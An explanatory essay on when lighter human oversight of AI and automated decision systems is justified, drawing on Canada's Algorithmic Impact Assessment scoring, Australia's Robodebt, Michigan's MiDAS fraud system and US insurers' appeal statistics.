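# When lighter human oversight of AI systems is justified

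## What human oversight of AI consists of and why people reduce it

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement by which people check, correct, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Hospitals, benefit offices, insurers, employers and software firms that use AI must each decide which outputs a person checks, when, and how closely. In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve every output before it takes effect. Anything less is lighter oversight, in which people check fewer outputs, check them later, or check them less thoroughly.

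Some definitions are narrower. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS, which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on supervision while the system is running because a person can then still stop an output before it reaches anyone. The wider definition also includes later checks, when some of the harm may already have happened.

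### The forms of oversight

Under prior approval, an AI system's output takes effect only after a person accepts it. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (Singapore Personal Data Protection Commission, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

In live monitoring, by contrast, the system acts by default, and a person watches so that they can intervene. Satellite navigation works in roughly this way. The device plots the route, and the driver changes it mid-trip after seeing a traffic jam ahead.

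After-the-fact review starts once outputs have taken effect. For example, a firm's expenses software might pay claims as they come in, and an accountant might compare them with the receipts at the end of the month. The accountant may check every claim or only some. A random selection, called an audit sample, lets the firm estimate how often the software gets a claim wrong, which it can't do from claims chosen because they looked odd.

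The lightest form of oversight is appeals alone, where people in the organisation review a case only if the person affected complains. For example, when a photo-sharing site's filter takes down a holiday picture, an employee looks at it only if the owner objects. This leaves the people hurt by errors to find them, and some will never notice or won't know they can object.

Many guidelines instead describe a human as "in", "over" or "out of" the loop. The first two terms correspond to prior approval and live monitoring. "Out of the loop" is less precise, because it covers every system that runs without a human override, whether the company audits it every week or never checks it.

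One system can also combine several forms of oversight. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions, often many in sequence, such as editing files or making payments. It sets out four degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. In the third, the person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, the person approves nothing but may audit the record afterwards. Under the second and third, the same agent needs prior approval for some actions and has lighter oversight for the rest.

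### What oversight costs

The most obvious reason to reduce human oversight is the staff time it takes. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Singapore, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, according to PDPC. If a person spent ten seconds checking each one, Grab would need over 800 people checking at all times. Grab concluded that human review on that scale was not feasible and that a poor match between driver and passenger seldom threatens anyone's life. It lets the software allocate trips alone and continuously reviews the model's performance. IMDA takes a similar view of AI agents, calling continuous human oversight of all their work "impractical at scale".

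Checking also delays the people the organisation serves. A passenger whose allocation sits in a reviewer's queue waits longer. Checking uses up reviewers' attention too, which is harder to see in a budget. A reviewer who has confirmed obvious cases all morning has less attention left for a difficult one.

Whether human checking is worth these drawbacks depends on what it would prevent. In the first of two invented examples, an online shop's assistant answers customers' messages. When someone reports a late parcel or a chipped mug, the assistant reads the order record and can grant a small refund without asking anyone. If it gets a case wrong, the shop refunds money it didn't owe or a customer with a fair complaint gets nothing.

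The other system belongs to a welfare agency. It compares the income that recipients declared with other official records and stops the payment if the two differ. A mismatch may be due to fraud, an employer mistyping a figure, or a wage arriving a few days into the next month. The recipient may first learn of the problem when the money doesn't arrive.

Both examples have real counterparts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The paper calls the losses trivial but the pattern of failure worrying. The agent did some tasks competently, failed unpredictably at others, and did not recognise when customers were exploiting it. The welfare system resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019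 and matched tax records against the income that benefit recipients had reported. Robodebt sent debt notices, whereas the invented system stops payments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper check, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

In the two invented cases, delay is a much stronger argument against human review in the shop than in the agency. A shop customer has to wait for the money if an employee must approve each refund. If a caseworker must approve each decision to stop a payment, the recipient keeps receiving it until the caseworker has reviewed the decision, and the agency bears the cost of the wait.

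### Matching automation to consequences

The idea that people should automate more where mistakes do less harm is older than modern AI and comes from engineers who worked on vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people on the surface control underwater craft and their mechanical arms, including craft that do part of the work by themselves. Their report introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom, the human does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level up, it announces the action early enough for the human to stop it, and above that, it acts first and reports afterwards. These levels correspond to prior approval, live monitoring and after-the-fact review. At the top, the computer acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. The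 scale doesn't include guidance on which level suits which task, however, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

In the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel recommended a high degree of automation for decisions that involve little uncertainty and risk. Where uncertainty and risk are greater, the panel said the computer should at most suggest an option, unless designers could show how they would prevent controllers from losing vigilance, skill and their grasp of the situation. When the computer suggests a single action, the panel recommended that the controller carry it out by hand or by voice, because doing so encourages the controller to review the suggestion first.

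Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned this into a general method. They divided a job into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. They judged a design first by its effect on the human operator, including workload and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They defined the risk of a decision as the severity of an error's consequences multiplied by the error's probability, and treated low-risk decisions as strong candidates for high automation, partly because operators who must take part in every simple decision may have no capacity left for the important ones. They also accepted high automation for some very dangerous decisions where no human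 could react in time, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

Much current guidance descends from this method. PDPC asks organisations to place each use of AI on a grid of severity and probability of harm, and to consider other factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether a human could feasibly take part. The method is harder to apply in an office than in a control room. A controller watches a physical process in which failures tend to be visible, as when two aircraft come too close together. On a welfare agency's screen, a payment that the system stopped wrongly looks the same as one it stopped rightly, and the agency may have no good figures for the severity and probability that the method multiplies.

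### Four grounds for lighter oversight

Organisations usually defend lighter oversight for one or more of four reasons, each of which depends on a factual assumption that may be false.

The first premise is that the stakes are low, meaning that uncorrected errors do little harm, both to each person affected and in total across all the cases the system handles. A shop that points out how small each refund is has addressed the harm to each customer but not the total.

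Another reason for reducing oversight is that someone can reverse the system's mistakes. Organisations can usually point to a means of doing this, such as an appeals procedure or a way to restore a stopped payment. But this justifies lighter oversight only if people in fact notice errors, challenge them and get them undone soon enough to prevent most of the harm. A welfare agency may restore every payment that a recipient successfully contests, but still leave those recipients without rent money while they wait.

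Organisations also argue that a human can override the system. This assumes that someone sees the case, can tell that the output is wrong, and has the authority and the will to replace it. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The argument is an awkward defence of lighter checking, because a person who looks at fewer cases has fewer chances to override anything.

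The last reason people give for reducing oversight is that the system only supplies material and a person makes the decision. This assumes that the person who signs the decision makes it independently, so that the output has no material influence on the result. The EDPS doubts that organisations can take this for granted. It wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is in effect deciding, and to oversee it accordingly.

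In practice, the grounds for lighter oversight depend on one another. One of PDPC's worked examples is an online shop that recommends food products with no human involvement. PDPC rates the harm of a bad recommendation as low because shoppers ultimately decide for themselves whether to buy. This judgement about stakes assumes that shoppers make their own choices, and the low rating would no longer hold if they didn't.

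### Three positions

The most common view among regulators and engineers is that oversight should be proportionate to risk. Attention is limited, so an organisation should focus it where errors do the most damage. IMDA applies this principle by reserving human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the air traffic panel took the same view. PDPC asks organisations to weigh their commercial objectives against the risks of using AI, so the organisation that saves money from lighter checking also judges whether lighter checking is safe. Proportionality is a sound principle, but it gives little protection if nobody tests the organisation's risk assessment against results.

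Others hold that a human should always be involved in significant decisions about people, however well the system performs. EU data protection law partly reflects this view by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, though lawmakers have delayed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues report. The best argument for the position is that someone whose income has just stopped can reasonably want a person who will listen to facts missing from the records, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. A low average error rate does not meet that need. The weak point is enforcement, because a caseworker can satisfy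 a rule requiring human involvement by approving a stop in payments within seconds, without listening to anyone.

That worry leads to the third position, that human review often adds little and organisations shouldn't rely on it. The EDPS warns that putting a person into the process probably won't by itself stop a system from harming people or treating them wrongly. It cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. It also describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into categories. Advisers could override the system, but they had heavy workloads and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS still regards review as one safeguard among several, though one that doesn't excuse deploying a faulty system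 and is worth having only when reviewers get the time, information and authority to do it. A sceptic could instead drop the review and put the money into testing, or refuse to use the system for that decision at all.

The three camps largely agree about the shop's refunds but disagree about the welfare system. Someone who believes in proportionality wants a caseworker to approve each stop because a wrong one can do serious damage. Someone who believes that people are owed a human decision wants the same approval even if errors are rare. The sceptic questions whether the caseworker would see anything the system missed, and would rather fix the income matching first. Part of this disagreement is about the catch rate, the fraction of the system's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. The sceptic has much less to object to if caseworkers catch most wrong stops, but review can't be justified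 as protection against error if they catch almost none. The catch rate can't settle whether a recipient is owed a human decision.

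## Judge how much harm an error can do

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) also recommends matching oversight to risk in automated decision-making (ADM). To do this, an organisation first has to grade the risk of its own system.

### What goes into a grade

The grade starts with the harm to one person. If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses perhaps $15. If the welfare agency wrongly stops a payment, the recipient may lose $800, and the harm is greater than that amount if the household has no savings. The harm depends on the amount, who is affected and how long the error lasts.

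The number of cases comes next. The expected harm in a year is:

cases handled × share of cases decided wrongly × average harm per uncorrected error

Suppose the shop's assistant settles 400,000 complaints a year, the agency's system stops 10,000 payments, and both get 2% wrong. The shop makes 8,000 errors that cost $120,000 in all, and the agency makes 200 that cost $160,000. The totals are close on these invented figures, but the shop's 8,000 customers will hardly notice their losses, while some of the 200 households may lose their homes.

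An organisation also needs to know whether an error will repeat. Caseworkers make different mistakes on different days, but a software fault recurs in every case of the same kind, so it can harm thousands of people before anyone notices it.

### Canada's scoring procedure

Canada's federal government has perhaps the most complete procedure in use for turning such judgements into oversight rules. Departments must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, for any system they want to make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. They do this at the start of design and again before launch, then publish the final result.

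The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them, worth up to 52 points, concern impact: effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. The 16 questions on data are worth up to 55 points. The rest cover the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to manage the risks, such as consulting people, keeping an audit trail or protecting privacy.

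The department's risk score, expressed as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements for each level, including how much a human must be involved.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
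| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Same as Level I |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | A human must make the final decision, and people must step in at specific points before it |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Same as Level III |

The table follows the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for that amendment, kept the same division between the lower and upper levels but added that at Levels I and II people must take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The tool's current guidance, from May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

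A system with 48 risk points has 28.4% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. But if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the system's risk score falls by 15% to 40.8 points. That is 24.1% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level I.

The drop from Level II to Level I doesn't change the requirements for human involvement, because a system may decide alone at either level. Under the 2023 text, however, the department no longer needs a review by an outside expert, a study of how the system affects different groups, or a public notice that a system takes part in the decision. It also no longer has to give each person it refuses a benefit an explanation of their own case, since a general explanation on a website is enough at Level I. For example, a Level II assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada allows the system to decide without a human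 but requires the department to notify the public and get an expert review.

Further up the scale, the same deduction matters much more. A system with 95 points scores 56.2%, which puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 80.75 points, or 47.8%, and the system may then decide alone. The department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions carry 67 points, five more than it needs. Many of those points reward good record-keeping, such as a log of changes to the model. Good records may make errors rarer or easier to trace, but they don't reduce the harm a wrong refusal does to the person who receives it.

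### How a score can come out too low

Departments often won't know every answer, particularly at the design stage. When they don't, the Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option. If missing answers take six points off a system that would score 48 with full information, it falls to Level I even with no mitigation.

The rule is practical early in a project, when so much is uncertain that scoring every gap at the maximum would push harmless systems into the top levels. The second assessment also gives the department a chance to correct the first. But the rule still rewards a department for not finding out. A more cautious organisation would give each unknown the highest plausible score in the assessment before launch, so that it reduces oversight only after somebody has checked.

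The weighting can also hide severe harm. Questions about data carry more points than questions about impact, although they do deserve some weight because sensitive records can leak and bad records cause errors. Because the method adds all the points together, a low score for data can offset drastic consequences. A system that scored the maximum on every question about the decision and its impact, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 35.5%. That would put it at Level II, where it could decide without a human. Almost any real system would score some points for its data, but this one would need 27 more to reach Level III. An organisation that borrows the method could add a rule that a single answer of "irreversible" or "very high impact" requires a human decision, whatever the total.

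The meaning of the levels has also changed. In the guidance for an earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the levels ranged from brief, reversible effects to perpetual, irreversible ones. The current guidance treats duration and reversibility as two factors among several, including the system's setting and the risk in its data. This covers more kinds of risk but makes a level harder to interpret. Level II may now describe a system whose effects fade in weeks, or one with lasting effects and harmless data. The old score was also a sum, so the earlier description was always simpler than the actual calculation.

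The number of people affected hardly changes the score. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about what proportion of clients the department will apply the system to, but not about how many. The answer is "100%" for a programme that puts all of its 300 clients through a system, but "0 to 25%" for one that puts through a fifth of its 5 million clients, which is a million people. The Secretariat does suggest repeating the assessment more often where volumes are high.

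### The Employment Insurance model

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for Employment Insurance, the country's benefit for people who lose their jobs. Staff have to recalculate the benefit when new information about a claim arrives, such as another employment record. About 300,000 of these tasks had come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained the model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department could then close the "no change" tasks and have officers work on the others.

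The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, so it may close a task without a human. Eighteen points came from the data questions, including four for using personal information and four for connecting to other IT systems. The effect on people's economic interests added one point, for "little to no impact". Officials answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the effects would be reversible and brief. To explain why the effects would be brief, they wrote about reducing the backlog, which is no reason to think an underpayment would be brief.

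The department's stated worst case is a claimant who qualifies for a higher rate but whom the model puts in the "no change" group. The department reports that the model identifies "no change" claims accurately 90% of the time, which could mean two things. If 90% of the claims in that group belong there, every 100,000 closed tasks include 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. If the model finds 90% of the claims that truly need no change, we can't tell from the figure how many other claims the model closes by mistake. Anyone deciding how closely to check the closed tasks needs to know which meaning is correct.

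Level I may still be reasonable here. Without the model, the same people might wait in the backlog for their money. Officers also check a random selection of "no change" claims by hand, and recalculate any claim if the client asks. The random checks protect clients more, because few people ask about money they don't know they are missing.

The result was also close to Level II. Thirty points is 23.8% of the 126-point maximum in the Secretariat's earlier guidance, and three more points would have raised the level. Another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, apparently an earlier assessment of the same project, has only 27 points but is at Level II, probably because the tool's maximum changed between the two assessments.

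### Scores and lists

Canadian departments score their own AI systems, and the assessments vary in quality. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye interviewed two officials who oversee the assessment tool. IT departments had often run the early assessments, and one of the officials doubted that technical staff without a background in law or human rights could do them well. Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, which lets outsiders examine and dispute them. An immigration lawyer, for example, learned from a document released with one assessment that travel history and country of origin affected how a system sorted applicants.

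Legislators can make this judgement for organisations by listing high-risk uses in law. The EU's list includes uses in education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025). The law has exemptions, but a provider can't make a listed use low-risk just by involving a human, according to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance.

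The two methods can give very different results for hiring tools. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment using artificial intelligence AI to automate candidate evaluations* gave 28 points, or Level I, to a pilot that assesses job applicants, whereas employment is on the EU's list. The Canadian pilot let candidates choose the automated assessment, ask for another procedure and appeal the result, so the low score may be fair. A list takes little account of such differences within a category. It also treats a tool for 40 applicants much like one for 4 million, and misses harmful uses that legislators didn't foresee. It would leave out the shop's refund assistant even if the assistant short-changed many customers.

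The two methods fail in different cases, so an organisation can use both. A low score shouldn't be enough to justify light checking of a use that the law lists as high-risk, and the organisation still has to score any use that the law doesn't list.

### One fault, many people

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one bad calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. It spread each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, then compared the result with the income they had reported. Someone might have earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$15,600 averaged A$600 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$600 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The averaging did little harm to people with steady wages, but it could produce a false debt for anyone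 who worked irregularly, as many people who need benefits do.

In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, which it began to refund in 2020. On average, it claimed about A$4,100 per person and took about A$2,000 from each person who paid. An official looking at one file would have seen a moderate debt that the recipient could dispute. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Anyone who judged the scheme by a typical case would have missed both its scale and its worst consequences.

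Robodebt was also technically simple, and Canada's method might not have flagged it. The sums were easy to explain and the software didn't learn, so the questions about the algorithm would have added few points. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that only automate calculations. It does cover systems that match data for an officer to use, so it should have covered Robodebt. But officials who regarded averaging as only a calculation could have concluded that they didn't need an assessment.

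Similar errors have happened outside Australia. *AI under supervision*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that authorities wrongly asked over 20,000 parents to repay significant amounts, which left many in financial difficulty.

An average error rate does not show whether a system is prone to this kind of failure. Suppose two systems each handle 100,000 cases a year and get 1% wrong on average. In the first, errors are independent, so the yearly count stays near 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. The second has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a fault that spoils every case. It also averages 1,000 errors a year, but on average it makes none in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining year. An appeals office staffed for 1,000 complaints a year could cope with the first system but would be overwhelmed when the fault occurred in the second. Most real systems fall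 between the two, and an organisation that judges systems only by their average error rate will treat them all alike.

Shared faults are at least easier to find. If a fault affects 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. But the checker must also recognise the error, and a caseworker who relied on the same averaged income would have confirmed the debt.

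### One model, many employers

A single model can also repeat its errors across organisations. If an employer's AI screening wrongly rejects a candidate, being able to apply elsewhere limits the harm only if other employers judge the candidate differently.

Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.032%, which leaves about three people without an interview. If all five use the same model in the same way, they reject the same 2,000 people. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records.

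Employers' judgements were never fully independent, since the same gap in a CV puts off many recruiters, so the real contrast is smaller. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured such overlap by comparing the number of people every system fails with the number expected if the systems erred independently. In its experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased the overlap. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found similar overlap in commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. When one of these systems improved, it seldom did so on the cases that all the others got wrong.

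Neither paper measures how many job seekers real employers have shut out, but both give reason to doubt that a person whom one system fails will do better with the next. Employers may lose as well. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's own method.

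An employer can ask its supplier how many competitors use the same model and whether they use the same settings. If most competitors use the same model with the same settings, a rejection may shut the applicant out of a whole line of work, and the employer should rate the harm as more serious.

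## Check whether a wrong decision can be undone in practice

Canada's questionnaire gives points for effects that are hard to reverse, and a department with an appeals procedure can easily answer that the effects are reversible. But the procedure shows only that a rule or technical function exists for undoing a decision (formal reversibility). Lighter oversight requires that people actually get errors undone in time to prevent most of the harm (practical reversibility).

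The welfare agency system's decisions are formally reversible because a caseworker can restore a stopped payment in a minute. Whether they can be undone in practice depends on what happens before anyone asks the caseworker to restore the payment.

### From a mistake to its correction

When the agency wrongly stops a payment, the recipient first has to realise the decision is a mistake. They will notice the money is missing, but if the letter cites a mismatch with official records, they may assume they filled in a form wrongly. Other errors are harder to spot. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening system rarely learns how it scored anyone else.

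The recipient must also know that they can challenge the decision and have the means to do so. Even a free challenge may require a day off work, a payslip from a former employer and a form submitted before a deadline. A competent reviewer must then look beyond the records that caused the system's error. Finally, the agency has to restore the payment before the recipient falls behind on rent.

Some people drop out at each step. Suppose the system wrongly stops 200 payments a year, as in the earlier example, and 80% of the recipients (160) recognise the mistake. Of these, 75% (120) know they can challenge it, and 60% of those (72) do so in time. Reviewers decide 75% of the challenges correctly, so 54 people get their payments back. By then, restoring the payment undoes 60% of the harm on average. Multiplying the five rates gives the recoverable share, the average fraction of an error's harm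 that somebody later undoes, counting errors nobody notices as zero:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.162

The agency would undo about 16% of the harm, although none of the five rates looks alarming by itself. About $134,000 of the $160,000 in yearly harm estimated earlier would remain. Perfect reviewers would raise the share undone to only 21.6%, and if all five rates were 90%, it would be only 59%.

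The agency can do better by auditing a sample of cases instead of waiting for complaints. If staff find a wrongly stopped payment and restore it, the recipient doesn't have to recognise the mistake or challenge it. A small sample contains few of the errors, but it can reveal a fault that caused others too, and staff can then check every other case for it.

The calculation also assumes that everyone suffers equally. If the people who suffer most are also the most likely to miss the deadline, perhaps because they are ill or have had to move, the true share is below 16%.

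The shop's errors are much easier to undo. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund replies to the message, an employee checks the order record, and the money arrives the next day. But many customers won't bother to complain over $15, and those who received a refund they weren't owed have no reason to write. The shop therefore can't use complaints to work out how much its assistant is giving away.

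### How often people appeal

US health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on appeals. Many require prior authorisation, which means they review the doctor's request and must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Some use AI to review these requests, but the figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

The fullest data are on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, which left about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of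 the denials they reconsidered, or about 9% of all denials (roughly 380,000).

Appeals are much rarer in the plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims for care that patients had already received. Customers appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals overturned roughly one denial in a thousand.

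Many of those denials did little harm or were correct. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25% of denials and a lack of medical necessity for only 5%. A clinic may also submit a new claim instead of appealing, and the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one.

But some people probably also don't appeal because they don't know the procedure. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert. Only one in ten insured adults who had an insurance problem in the previous year had filed a formal appeal.

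KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. The 67% figure is not directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can work out from these percentages what share of all denials they overturned. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

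The way a programme organises appeals may also affect how many succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. Federal inspectors have suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more closely the first time.

### Why a high success rate can mislead

Appealed denials are not a random sample, because a doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the papers are at hand and the treatment is expensive. An 80.7% success rate on appeal therefore doesn't establish that most denials are mistakes, or that insurers correct most of their mistakes. Even a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

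The 80.7% success rate on appeal doesn't show what share of all wrong denials were corrected. Suppose, for simplicity, that insurers overturned exactly the appealed denials that were wrong. If 10% of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were also wrong, appeals corrected about half of all wrong denials. If 40% were wrong, appeals corrected only about a fifth.

The same difficulty arises in judging a single insurer. Patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials in 2024, and Kaiser overturned 51% of those, so appeals undid less than 1% of its denials. Kaiser's denials may be unusually sound, because it mostly runs its own hospitals and works with its own medical group, or its patients may not be challenging the wrong ones. To find out, someone would have to review a random sample of the denials that patients didn't appeal.

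### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed tens of thousands of decisions that nobody had appealed. The agency had launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to handle benefit claims and detect fraud. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that MiDAS could flag a claim, send the claimant a questionnaire, decide whether there was fraud, issue the notice and begin collecting the money. It decided using "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of rules, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

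Not replying to the questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud. Claimants had ten days to answer, according to the complaint as summarised in an earlier ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. The penalty was four times the amount supposedly obtained by fraud.

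Many of the accusations came from averaging earnings, as in Robodebt, though MiDAS averaged them over a quarter rather than a year. Human involvement didn't remove the fault. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covered a batch of cases in which staff had played some part. The agency had overturned 6,872 of them, and in 72% of those it had originally averaged the person's wages.

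#### The appeals that existed on paper

Under Michigan law, claimants could challenge a finding by asking the agency to reconsider, appealing to an administrative judge, requesting a rehearing, going to an appeals commission and then going to court (Sixth Circuit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). But the finding became final if they didn't take the first step within 30 days.

Grant Bauserman met that deadline. As the Michigan Supreme Court recounted in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearings office, which sent it back. In June 2015, the agency took his tax refund while the protest was still unresolved. It declared its findings void in September, almost ten months after making them, and later returned the money.

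Teddy Broe missed the deadline to appeal because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. He wrote to the agency in April 2015. It took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late, but ruled in his favour in November, nearly 16 months after the original finding.

Both men eventually got their money back, but most people never appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the state reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and reviewers reversed 85% of them. They also reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had referred to an investigator. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of more than 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

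In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the findings now known to be wrong.

The state said that in most reversed cases, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The agency could fairly have asked them to repay the money, but it had no grounds to call them fraudsters or charge them the penalty.

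#### What the state took and when it paid

The state seized wages, tax refunds and other assets, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). The public broadcaster WKAR (2017) reported that the state also brought criminal charges against 186 people and dropped the charges in 2017. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later.

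The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Two years later, it was still refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, so some of those accused in late 2013 had waited almost four years. The refunds covered the money the state had taken, but claimants had to sue for compensation for the damage that followed.

Bauserman filed a class action in September 2015. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, whereas Carr puts the number wrongly accused at around 40,000. One reason for the gap was a 2019 ruling that limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015.

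That cut-off excluded Karl Williams, one of the men who brought the case. In July 2017, almost two years after the agency switched off automatic fraud findings, he said the state was still taking part of his wages, according to Michigan Public's *"Harsh result" state says, but some in wrongful unemployment fraud claims waited* (2017). At the end of the process, in July 2024, 377 potential class members still risked losing their payment if they did not return a signed form, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

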